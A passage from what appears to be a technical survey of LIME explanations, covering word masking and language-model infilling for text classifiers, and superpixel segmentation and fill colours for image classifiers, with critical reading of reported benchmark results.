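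Hase and colleagues also changed how the classifier was trained. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods, including deletion, almost disappeared. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. This helps someone who is still building a classifier, but not someone who must explain an existing one, because retraining produces a different classifier.

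### Infilling by a masked language model

A masked language model predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Kim and colleagues and Harbecke and Alt both used BERT for this, separately from the classifier under study. Their methods score one word at a time:

1. Hide the word and let the language model give each candidate for the gap a probability.
2. Put candidates into the gap one at a time and run the classifier on each version.
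3. Average the classifier's scores, weighting each by the candidate's probability.
4. Compare this average with the score for the original text.

The average in step 3 is

$$\bar f_{-i}=\sum_{v} p(v\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{i\to v}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, $p(v\mid x_{-i})$ is the language model's probability for candidate $v$, and $f(x_{i\to v})$ is the classifier's score with $v$ in the gap. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 samples instead.

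In the example with the comma, the candidate "a" gives a score of 0.977, almost the same as the original. The candidate "not" gives 0.457, but its probability is only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001. On 500 film-review sentences, words that people had tagged as neutral scored an average of 0.053 with infilling and 0.175 with padding. Kim and colleagues also replaced words in order of importance and tracked how fast the prediction weakened. Infilling again did better than padding, but the test took its replacements from the same language model that infilling uses, which gave infilling an advantage.

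Infilling also changes what the score means, because it compares a word with its likely alternatives rather than with its absence. In a negative review that used "bit" to soften "disappointing", infilling scored "bit" as evidence against the negative label, because likelier words such as "very" would have made the sentence harsher. Harbecke and Alt examined "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly labelled negative. Of the methods they compared, only those based on infilling gave "forced" high importance. BERT's suggested replacements included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", each of which turned the prediction positive even though "condescending" was still there. The high score for "forced" therefore depends partly on how strongly "warm", a word that isn't in the review, affects the classifier's prediction.

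A word that the context makes obvious can get a score near zero even if the classifier relies on it. This happens to "York" if the language model almost always restores it between "New" and "City". Harbecke and Alt therefore describe their score as the value of the information that a word adds.

These differences are large in practice. The correlation between infilling and deletion scores was 0.60 on a dataset similar to SNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA, where the task is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The figures do not show which method is right. On CoLA, a classifier should react when a deletion breaks the grammar, so deletion may be a reasonable test there.

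Hase and colleagues included infilling in their accuracy test, where it regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method. This is weak evidence that infilled text is more off-distribution than text full of mask tokens, because infilling can change the correct label. If the language model replaces "terrible" with "great", a perfect classifier will change its prediction, and the test will count that as an error.

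LIME also hides about half the words in an average copy. With 20 plausible candidates per gap, two gaps give 400 versions to score, and each further gap multiplies that number by 20. The language model's predictions get worse as more context is hidden, which is why Kim and colleagues stopped their replacement test at 20% of the tokens. Because the same mask can be filled in different ways, the replacements also add randomness.

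### Free paraphrase and controlled infilling

Large language models can fill many gaps at once or rewrite a whole text. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write variations of the original text. These can contain words that the original lacks, and the procedure ensures that they cover every class. Ordinary deletion may never produce a text of the opposite class, which leaves the surrogate little to learn from. LLiMe also returns the edits that most affect the prediction, so a user can see how to change the outcome.

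A free paraphrase is hard to describe with a mask. If "The plot was dull" becomes "I nearly fell asleep", every word changes, along with the grammar and tone, so a surrogate cannot separate the effects of these changes on the score. *LIME-LLM*, from January 2026, makes this objection and proposes a stricter procedure. It draws a set of distinct masks and has a language model write exactly one text for each. The language model must leave the kept words unchanged and fill only the gaps.

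Half of the texts use a neutral infill, which should preserve the classifier's predicted label, and the rest use a boundary infill, which should change it. If "great" is hidden in "The film was great", a neutral infill might produce "The film was superb" and a boundary infill "The film was awful". For boundary infills, the masks are more likely to cover words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, so that the language model can reverse the meaning. The prompt also forbids synonyms for these words, because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when they should replace it with "great".

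The proximity weight is the average of two cosine similarities between the original $x$ and the new text $x_z$:

$$\pi_x(x_z)=\tfrac12\bigl(\cos_{\text{words}}(x,x_z)+\cos_{\text{meaning}}(x,x_z)\bigr).$$

One similarity measure compares word counts, and the other compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. "The film was awful" shares three of its four words with "The film was great", so its word similarity is 0.75. If its embedding similarity were 0.45, its weight would be the average of the two, 0.60. In the experiments, this mixture did best only on HateXplain, a set of hateful and offensive posts. Word counts alone did better on CoLA, and embeddings alone did better on SST-2.

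### The LIME-LLM experiment

The researchers explained BERT classifiers on 150 texts, 50 each from SST-2, HateXplain and CoLA. They used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and only ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 texts per explanation. The researchers compared the results with human rationales, the words that people marked as the reason for a label.

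The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when marked words are at the top of the list. Unlike the other methods in the table, Integrated Gradients needs access to the classifier's internals, because it computes importance from the network's gradients.

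| Method | SST-2 ROC | SST-2 PR | HateXplain ROC | HateXplain PR | CoLA ROC | CoLA PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.210 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.299 | 0.480 | 0.312 | 0.391 | 0.261 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.483 | 0.579 | 0.491 | 0.540 | 0.402 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.425 | 0.627 | 0.485 | 0.598 | 0.457 |

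LIME-LLM has the highest ROC-AUC on all three sets. In PR-AUC, Integrated Gradients beats it on SST-2 and HateXplain, and PartitionSHAP also beats it on SST-2. The researchers suggest that fluent infilling spreads importance over whole phrases, while people mark single words. With only 50 texts per set, small differences such as 0.681 versus 0.665 could easily be due to chance.

LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 43 of the 50 HateXplain posts (86%), probably because the language model's safety filters blocked paraphrases of hateful text. LLiMe was also slower than LIME-LLM. It took 11 hours and 3,550 language model calls for the 150 texts, while LIME-LLM took just under an hour and 150 calls.

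However, twenty texts are few for a regression. If a sentence has more than 19 distinct words, the regression has more unknowns (one coefficient per word plus the intercept) than texts to fit. Many sets of coefficients then fit equally well, and the surrogate's penalty determines which set is chosen.

### Why LIME scored below chance

LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA, which *LIME-LLM* attributes to broken text that provides no signal. But an explanation without any signal would score about 0.5. LIME ranked marked words below unmarked ones in about three quarters of pairs, and its score barely changed over 30 random seeds. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. PartitionSHAP, which *LIME-LLM* also describes as deleting tokens, scored above 0.5 on every dataset.

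A reversed sign would explain this pattern. The LIME package explains class 1 by default, whichever class the classifier predicted. In the usual coding of CoLA, class 1 means "acceptable", but every test sentence was unacceptable. A word that made the classifier reject the sentence would get a negative coefficient and fall to the bottom of the list. The ranking would also be reversed for HateXplain, because class 1 is "normal" in the common release and the test included no normal posts. SST-2 had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the ranking would be right for half of them and reversed for the rest. That would give a score of about 0.5 however good the explanations were, and LIME scored 0.510.

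This remains an inference, because *LIME-LLM* gives no rule for choosing the class or handling signs, but it fits all three results, and rerunning LIME for the predicted class would easily settle it. The bandwidth also needs checking, because *LIME-LLM* reports using a default of 0.75, while the package's documented default for text is 25. Until someone repeats the comparison, the reported gains over LIME of 34% to 135% are not good evidence that fluent text gives better explanations. LLiMe's scores below 0.5 need a similar check.

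### Agreement with people and faithfulness to the classifier

Human rationales show why a person would choose a label. A classifier can reach the same label for other reasons, as the newsgroup classifier did when it relied on "Posting" and "Host". A faithful explanation of that classifier would score worse against human rationales than an unfaithful one that highlighted religious words. Using only correct predictions doesn't remove the problem, since a shortcut often gives the right answer.

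The rationales also have weaknesses. Annotators agreed only moderately on HateXplain, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For SST-2 and CoLA, the main text of *LIME-LLM* describes two people labelling the text independently, but an appendix describes two people verifying rationales written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier relative of the model that wrote LIME-LLM's infills. If the appendix is right, LIME-LLM's explanations may agree with the rationales partly because the two language models are similar.

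Tests on the classifier itself can rank methods differently from comparisons with human rationales. Hase and colleagues used two such tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall in the classifier's confidence when only the top-ranked words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those words disappear, so higher is better. On SNLI, LIME scored 20.0 for sufficiency and 82.2 for comprehensiveness, while Integrated Gradients scored 43.8 and 34.0. LIME beat Integrated Gradients on both measures on all five datasets in the main results, but Integrated Gradients did better on all three sets of human rationales.

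The datasets differ, and LIME had an advantage because it used the same attention mask as the tests. The tests also have a problem with off-distribution inputs. When Hase and colleagues trained the classifier on texts with missing tokens, LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 52.0 to 36.3. Even so, *LIME-LLM* reports no such test, so its results cannot show that its explanations are more faithful. In *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (2025), however, Angiulli and colleagues reported that an earlier version of LLiMe had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than well-known competitors.

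Boundary infills also change the meaning of a coefficient. Suppose a classifier gives "A great film" a score of 0.95, "A film" 0.60, "A fine film" 0.90 and "A terrible film" 0.05. Deleting "great" lowers the score by 0.35. With equal numbers of neutral and boundary infills, the average score without "great" is 0.475, so the word's coefficient is 0.95 − 0.475 = 0.475. With three neutral infills for every boundary infill, the coefficient drops to about 0.26. The coefficient averages the effects of replacing "great" with a near-synonym and with an opposite, in proportions that the user sets, and doesn't measure the effect of removing the word.

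The explanation can also reflect the language model's estimate of which words matter, because words that seem important are more likely to be hidden when the label is supposed to change. In an extreme case, a classifier responds only to the second word of a two-word text, and the surrogate is fitted to three texts.

| Text | "great" | "film" | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| great film | kept | kept | 0.9 |
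| great movie | kept | hidden | 0.9 |
| awful flop | hidden | hidden | 0.1 |

A surrogate with an intercept of 0.1, a coefficient of +0.8 for "great" and 0 for "film" fits all three scores exactly, but it attributes the whole effect to "great", which the classifier ignores. The text "awful film" would expose the mistake, since the classifier scores it 0.9 and the surrogate predicts 0.1. However, a language model used to reverse the sentiment won't necessarily keep "film" and change only "great". Randomly drawn masks would include the case where only "great" changes.

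The choice of language model affected LIME-LLM's results. With the classifiers unchanged, ROC-AUC on SST-2 was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. On HateXplain, it ranged from 0.550 with GPT-4.1 to 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash. These gaps could come from better infilling or from closer agreement between the language model and the annotators on which words are important. Testing a classifier with a planted shortcut, such as a meaningless word that decides the label, would help to distinguish these explanations, because nothing about that word would lead a language model to treat it as important.

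## Images: dividing the picture into regions

Before LIME can explain an image, an algorithm or a person has to divide it into regions. Photographs have no markers between their parts like the spaces between words in a text, and two algorithms can divide the same photograph very differently.

### Why single pixels do not work as units

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 50,176 pixels. If each pixel were a unit, the surrogate would have over 50,000 coefficients, but the LIME package makes only 1,000 perturbed copies of an image by default. More copies would not help much. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that the information in an image lies mainly in relationships between many pixels, so changing one pixel rarely affects the prediction. A pixel's coefficient would also mean little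 to a reader, because a single coloured dot does not show what it is part of.

Superpixels reduce the number of units to a manageable number. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analysed the package's default procedure on images with about 100 regions. Each pixel belongs to exactly one region and shares its coefficient with the rest of that region, so an explanation can't be more detailed than the regions. Smaller regions show more detail but need more copies of the image. In Garreau and Mardaoui's proof, the number of copies that guarantees stable coefficients grows with the seventh power of the number of regions, so doubling the regions multiplies it by 128. The default of 1,000 copies is far below this bound, though the bound is very conservative.

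### Grids and quickshift

The simplest division is a grid of equal rectangles. RISE, a related method that scores a region by the classifier's average output when the region is visible, uses a seven-by-seven grid. Because a grid doesn't follow the picture's content, one cell may contain half a dog's ear and a piece of sofa, and LIME gives both a single coefficient. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, a framework for explaining video classifiers, also note that a grid puts similar neighbouring pixels into different regions.

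LIME's default for images is quickshift, as *Inpainting Insights* (2026) confirms. Quickshift is a "mode-seeking" algorithm, which means that it groups pixels by the density peak they lead to:

1. Treat every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position.
2. Compute a density for each pixel, which is high if many pixels close by have a similar colour.
3. Link each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density, counting differences in colour as well as position.
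4. Remove every link longer than a maximum distance.
5. Make each group of pixels that are still linked a superpixel.

The density of pixel $i$ is

$$P_i=\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2+\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert^2}{2k^2}\right),$$

where $p$ is a pixel's position, $c$ its colour and $k$ the kernel size. The sum covers a square window that extends three kernel sizes in each direction. A third setting, the ratio, controls how much colour counts relative to position. According to the tutorial VLFeat's *Quick shift superpixels*, larger values give colour more importance.

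None of these settings fixes the number of regions, and users can't know it in advance. In *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, Garreau (2022) studied a slightly simplified version of the algorithm on flat areas, where the pixels differ only by random noise from the camera. When the maximum distance $d$ is no larger than the window's reach, quickshift creates about one region per $\pi d^2$ pixels. The Python library scikit-image sets the kernel size to 5 and the maximum distance to 10 by default, which gives about one region per 314 pixels. A 100 by 100 pixel patch of clear sky would then be divided into about 32 regions. Doubling both settings would reduce that to about 8. Garreau found roughly the same scaling on real photographs.

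In one example, quickshift cut a nearly uniform part of a photograph into 56 regions. The boundaries between these regions are arbitrary because the density peaks in such an area come from noise. Quickshift is much better at finding the boundary between two different colours. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users mark regions by hand before an algorithm subdivides them. It was a response to poor quickshift regions in noisy images and images with partly covered objects.

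### SLIC and other ways to control region size

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) uses the same five coordinates but lets the user ask for a number of regions. It adapts k-means, an algorithm that assigns points to the nearest of several centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points. For $k$ regions in an image of $N$ pixels, SLIC places the centres on a grid with spacing $S=\sqrt{N/k}$, then shifts each one slightly to avoid starting on an edge. It assigns pixels to centres and updates the centres until they barely move. Finally, it attaches any stray pixels to a nearby region.

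The distance from a pixel to a centre is

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in the picture, and $m$ the compactness. A high compactness produces regions that are almost square, and a low one lets them follow colours. With 49 regions in a 224-by-224 image, $S$ is 32. Suppose a pixel is 8 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 20, and 24 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 5. At a compactness of 10, the distances are 20.2 and 9.0, so the pixel joins B, which it resembles. At 40, they are 22.4 and 30.4, and it joins A, which is closer.

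Felzenszwalb's method starts with every pixel as its own group. It merges neighbouring groups if the difference across their border is small compared with the variation inside them. A scale setting influences the size of the regions but doesn't fix their size or number, and the result often mixes very large and very small regions. Compact watershed treats the picture as a landscape in which sharp changes of colour are ridges. It floods this landscape from several starting points and draws boundaries where the floods meet. In a demonstration on one photograph, scikit-image produced 194 regions with Felzenszwalb's method, 196 with SLIC, 256 with watershed and 695 with quickshift.

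Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, for a classifier that is linear in the pixel values, LIME's coefficient for a region is the sum of its pixels' contributions. If every pixel contributes equally, a region with four times the area gets four times the coefficient, so a list of the top five regions will favour large ones. The default proximity weights depend only on how many regions a copy hides, so hiding a sky that fills half the picture lowers a copy's weight by the same amount as hiding a speck. *Low-level building blocks*, part of the documentation for another LIME implementation, VisuaLIME, warns that the default distance is a poor measure when region sizes differ greatly.

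### An early test on blood cells

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, asked whether a different segmentation algorithm would bring explanations closer to what people consider relevant. They trained a network to detect malaria in pictures of blood cells, and it reached 96.4% accuracy. They then chose 100 pictures of infected cells that each had a single visible sign of infection, and marked that sign by hand. For the 85 pictures the network classified correctly, they compared the marked area with LIME's most important region using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover.

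Quickshift with its default settings scored 0.52, Felzenszwalb's method 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and compact watershed 0.98. But the researchers had tuned the other three algorithms to maximise this score. Tuning quickshift as well raised its score to 0.89, so most of the gap came from the settings rather than the algorithm.

The best scores also look suspiciously high. A Jaccard coefficient of 0.98 means that an automatically drawn region matched a hand-marked one almost pixel for pixel, and the standard deviation over 85 pictures was only 0.006. The calculation may have counted pixels outside both areas as agreement, in which case any small region would score well wherever it was. Even if the scores are right, they measure agreement with people, as comparisons with human rationales do for text. Schallner and colleagues cautioned that watershed's small, even regions might do worse where the relevant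 area is large and irregular.

### Grid against SLIC on ImageNet

Pihlgren and Främling tested explanations on the classifiers instead. They broke explanation methods into steps and combined the steps in over 300 ways. They ran every combination on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with the networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. This took close to a billion queries. They compared dividing the images with a seven-by-seven grid and with SLIC set to 49 regions, so the number of regions was about the same.

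They also tested smoothing. Instead of covering a region evenly, they made the fill strongest at its centre and let it fade towards the edges. The same fading mask can turn the regions' coefficients into a value for each pixel:

$$w_p=\frac{\sum_s w_s M_s(p)}{\sum_s M_s(p)},$$

where $w_s$ is the coefficient of region $s$ and $M_s(p)$ is the strength of its mask at pixel $p$. A pixel covered equally by two regions with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.4.

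To score an explanation, they hid the picture's pixels in ten steps, first from least to most important, then in reverse. They averaged the classifier's score over each sequence and subtracted the second average from the first. With a good explanation, the score stays high for as long as possible in the first sequence and falls quickly in the second, so a larger difference is better. The table shows results with Gaussian smoothing, in percentage points, averaged over networks, mask-drawing schemes and numbers of copies. Prediction difference analysis (PDA) scores a region by how far the classifier's output falls on average when the region is hidden.

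| Calculation | Grid, value per region | Grid, value per pixel | SLIC, value per region | SLIC, value per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15.0 | 16.8 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.6 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| PDA | 14.9 | 16.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 18.8 |

With one value per region, replacing the grid with SLIC improved every method by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the best and worst methods in a column differed by only about 1 point. This supports the paper's main conclusion that segmentation matters more than the formula for importance, which many papers concentrate on. The conclusion is weaker for values per pixel, where SLIC added only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as changing the method.

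Some of the gain from smoothing may come from how the test orders pixels. If all pixels in a region share one value, they tie, and the test hides them in an arbitrary order. Values per pixel break the ties, so the test hides the centre of an important region before its edges. The number of perturbed copies had a much larger effect than segmentation. With randomly drawn masks, LIME averaged 6.8 points with 50 copies, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with 4,000 or more. A user with few copies will probably gain more from adding copies than from changing the segmentation algorithm.

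### Regions from a foundation model

Quickshift and SLIC do not recognise objects, so they will cut a black-and-white dog into patches and may merge its grey paw with the pavement. Segment Anything (SAM), a network trained on a very large collection of images, can outline objects and their parts without first identifying them. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) use SAM to supply LIME's regions in a method called DSEG-LIME.

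SAM's segments can't be used directly as units because they overlap. For example, SAM may outline a person, the person's shirt and a button on the shirt. DSEG-LIME therefore processes the segments before using them as units.

1. SAM receives a grid of 32 by 32 points over the picture and proposes segments for everything it finds there.
2. The software discards segments smaller than 500 pixels.
3. For each pair of segments, it computes the share of one that lies inside the other. If the share is above a threshold, the inner segment becomes a child of the outer one.
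4. It removes redundant links, which leaves a tree with large objects at the top and their parts below.
5. It uses only the top level of the tree as units and gives any pixels that no segment covers to the nearest one.
6. LIME runs as usual on the resulting regions.

The measure in step 3 depends on which region's area is used as the total. If a shirt covers 3,000 pixels and 2,900 of them lie inside a person of 20,000 pixels, the share is 0.97 for the shirt and 0.145 for the person, so the shirt becomes the child. For more detail, users can set the depth to two. DSEG-LIME then divides the most important regions into their children and runs LIME again, much as MExGen divides important sentences into phrases.

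In the main experiment, the researchers explained the predictions of EfficientNetB4, an image network, for 100 pictures. They adjusted four older algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, around 21 per picture. Each explanation used 256 copies and highlighted at most three regions. In a separate study, 87 people ranked the five explanations of each of 20 pictures.

| Measure, with standard LIME | DSEG | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
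|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted regions alone keep the class (of 100) | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Hiding them changes the class (of 100) | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Average ranking by people (5 is best) | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

DSEG's clearest advantage is in the second row, and the limit of three regions probably explains much of it. If SAM outlines a dog as one region, hiding that region removes the whole dog, but if SLIC divides the dog into six, hiding three leaves half of it visible. DSEG's highlighted areas were also the largest on average. The results at a depth of two, where objects are divided into parts, fit this explanation. Hiding the highlighted regions changed the class for only 45 pictures, close to SLIC's 39, and showing only those regions kept the class the same for 63, fewer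 than SLIC's 74.

Incremental deletion removes regions in order of importance and tracks the classifier's confidence until the class changes. On EfficientNetB4, DSEG did worse on this measure than SLIC and watershed with standard LIME, but much better than both with three modified versions of LIME, scoring between 0.44 and 0.50. With standard LIME, it also did no better than SLIC on three other networks. The claim that DSEG beats the older algorithms on most measures is fair, but its advantage depends on the measure and the version of LIME.

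People showed a much clearer preference, putting DSEG first in 1,042 of 1,740 rankings (60%). However, they were asked which picture best explained the predicted concept. A neat cut-out of a guitar is a good illustration of "acoustic guitar" whether or not the classifier used the guitar to make its prediction. The rankings therefore show that the regions are easy to recognise, but not that the explanations are faithful.

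SAM can also fail completely. In a picture of a hermit crab on similarly coloured sand, it returned the whole image as one region, which left LIME nothing to compare. SLIC still divided the picture, so LIME had something to highlight. Knab and colleagues expect similar problems wherever finding the meaningful parts takes expert knowledge. Other foundation models can also supply regions. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) groups parts of an image by their features in DINOv3, another large vision network, typically producing 16 to 128 regions.

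### Regions people recognise and regions the classifier uses

Sokol and Flach argue that automatic superpixels may mean little to people, and that segmenting by object or letting users draw the regions usually works better. This is right when the classifier relies on a shortcut that has an outline, such as the snow behind a husky. If the snow forms one region, a large coefficient for it is easy to interpret, but quickshift might split it into dozens of patches with small, noisy coefficients.

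When a region covers a whole object, the explanation can't show which part of the object mattered. Knab and colleagues demonstrate this with a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 labelled "zebra". At a depth of one, DSEG-LIME highlighted the entire animal, as it would have whether the network had responded to the head, the legs or the coat. At a depth of two, it highlighted the striped parts. The tree solves the problem only if SAM outlines the part that matters. A banana in another picture had no child segments, so its explanation was the same at both depths.

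The classifier may also need more than the object, which a user who sees only the object outlined would not suspect. Chowdhury and Dubey (2026), in *MOXIE*, divided medical images into about 100 regions with SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method, watershed and a division that ignores colour. They kept the five regions LIME ranked as most important and blacked out the rest. On pictures of blood cells, the classifier's confidence changed by more than 0.9 in 76% to 80% of cases, whichever division they used. They then searched for sets of regions that would preserve the prediction. The classifier had identified one skin cancer with a confidence of 0.99, but a set covering mainly the centre of the lesion gave a confidence of only 0.02. A set with 36% of the regions, including surrounding skin and parts of the image's border, raised it to 0.69.

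Blacking out most of a picture changes it drastically, though, and the classifier's response to black may explain part of the result. The classifier predicted a common mole for 38 of the 50 skin images, and it remained almost fully confident when only about 1% of the picture was visible. Watershed and Felzenszwalb's method seemed to preserve predictions with fewer regions than SLIC, but their regions were larger, so region counts can also mislead.

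Segmentation can merge a small or thin cue with the object next to it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, a 2026 paper on shortcuts in image classifiers, found that one part of a skin-lesion model focused on coloured marker rings around benign lesions and very little on the lesions themselves. If a segmentation algorithm merges such a ring with the lesion, LIME gives both one coefficient, and the classifier appears to rely on the lesion. DSEG-LIME's size limit can have this effect. The software would discard the segment of a 22 by 22 pixel watermark, which has an area of 484, and assign its pixels to the nearest region if no larger segment covers them. An outline is even harder to isolate because it depends on the contrast between two regions.

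Dividing an image into regions cannot separate an object's texture from its shape or colour, because hiding a region removes all three. For a similar reason, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* shows no attribution maps for two datasets whose shortcuts were properties such as colour. Changing one property at a time is more informative. In *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026), researchers kept only the silhouette of each piece of a broken fresco, and performance dropped sharply. The classifier had relied on texture, edges and fine patterns inside the fragments, which highlighting a fragment could not have shown.

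## Images: what to put in place of a hidden region

LIME hides a region of an image by replacing its pixels. The 2016 paper used grey. The LIME package fills each region with its mean colour unless the user chooses a single colour for all regions. Other researchers have used blur, noise or content from a generative model. The same region can get a large positive coefficient, a negative one or zero, depending on what replaces it.

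### Why image classifiers need a fill

Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels. Every pixel must have a value, and none of the possible values means "missing". In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used black to stand for missing pixels, blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs and classifying them with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Across many photographs with half their area black, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter of the picture black, most of the predictions that changed had little to do with what was still visible.

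Vision transformers don't need a fill. They cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a token that records its position, and accept any number of tokens, so software can drop the tokens for hidden patches. The transformer in the same study usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Dropping tokens requires access to the inside of the model, as an attention mask does for text. Superpixels also don't line up with square patches, so Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a hidden superpixel touched, which removes slightly more of the picture than the mask specifies.

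### How the fill changes a coefficient

For a classifier that is linear in the pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui derived the exact effect of the fill. If the classifier multiplies pixel $u$ by the weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results, the LIME coefficient of region $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the region, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value in the original image, and $\bar\xi_u$ is its value in the fill. The formula holds for any bandwidth. Hiding a region changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount whatever else is hidden, so the surrogate can reproduce every score exactly, and the proximity weights make no difference.

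Suppose a greyscale picture has values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and two regions, snow and fur, of two pixels each. Both snow pixels have value 0.8 and weight 1. One fur pixel has value 0.2 and weight 0, and the other has value 0.6 and weight 2. The snow contributes 1.6 to the score and the fur 1.2, for a total of 2.8.

| Fill | Coefficient of the snow | Coefficient of the fur |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
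| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| White (1) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Each region's mean colour | 0 | 0.4 |

With the mean colour as the fill, the snow gets a coefficient of zero although it contributes more than half of the score. Its pixels are all the same colour, so the fill leaves them unchanged. With white as the fill, both regions get negative coefficients, because replacing either one with white raises the score. The coefficients are all calculated correctly, but they differ because each fill compares the region with a different alternative.

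A fixed colour has the same problem in regions that already have that colour. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME with black fill on a handwritten digit, using a linear classifier whose largest weights were in the lower right corner. The region in that corner was already entirely black, so its LIME coefficient was zero.

The problem also affects nonlinear classifiers. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that returns 1 if every pixel in a given shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With black fill and a large bandwidth, a region that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1, and if two regions share the shape, each gets 0.5. With mean-colour fill, a bright region may stay above the threshold when LIME hides it, in which case the detector still returns 1 and the region gets a coefficient near zero. A smooth patch of snow is such a region, so the wolf experiment in the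 2016 paper might have missed the snow if LIME had filled each region with its mean colour.

### The link to integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. At the original image it can be close to zero even for an important pixel, because a network that is already confident hardly reacts to small changes. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the original. With LIME's fill as the baseline, the importance of pixel $u$ is

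$$\mathrm{IG}_u=(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar\xi+\alpha(\xi-\bar\xi)\bigr)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the fill image to 1 at the original. For a linear classifier, the gradient is $\lambda_u$ everywhere, so summing $\mathrm{IG}_u$ over a region gives exactly LIME's coefficient. For other smooth classifiers, the sum approximates that coefficient.

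Garreau and Mardaoui tested the approximation on 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger photographs. For each image, they compared the five regions with the largest positive LIME coefficients to the five with the largest sums of integrated gradients. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, this time counting regions instead of area. Two unrelated lists would score about 0.05 on the larger photographs.

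| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| VGG-like network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Larger photographs | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | Larger photographs | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | Larger photographs | 159 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three of their five regions. The images and segmentation settings changed along with depth, so depth may not explain all of the drop from 0.71 to 0.43. The near-perfect match came from a network with only 35% accuracy.

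Integrated gradients needed 20 gradient computations per image, while LIME needed 1,000 queries. For a shallow, smooth network, integrated gradients could therefore give nearly the same ranking much faster. It can't replace LIME for a random forest, whose score changes in jumps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. It also shares LIME's problem with the fill, since both methods give a uniform region zero if the baseline is each region's mean colour.

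### Mean colour against black

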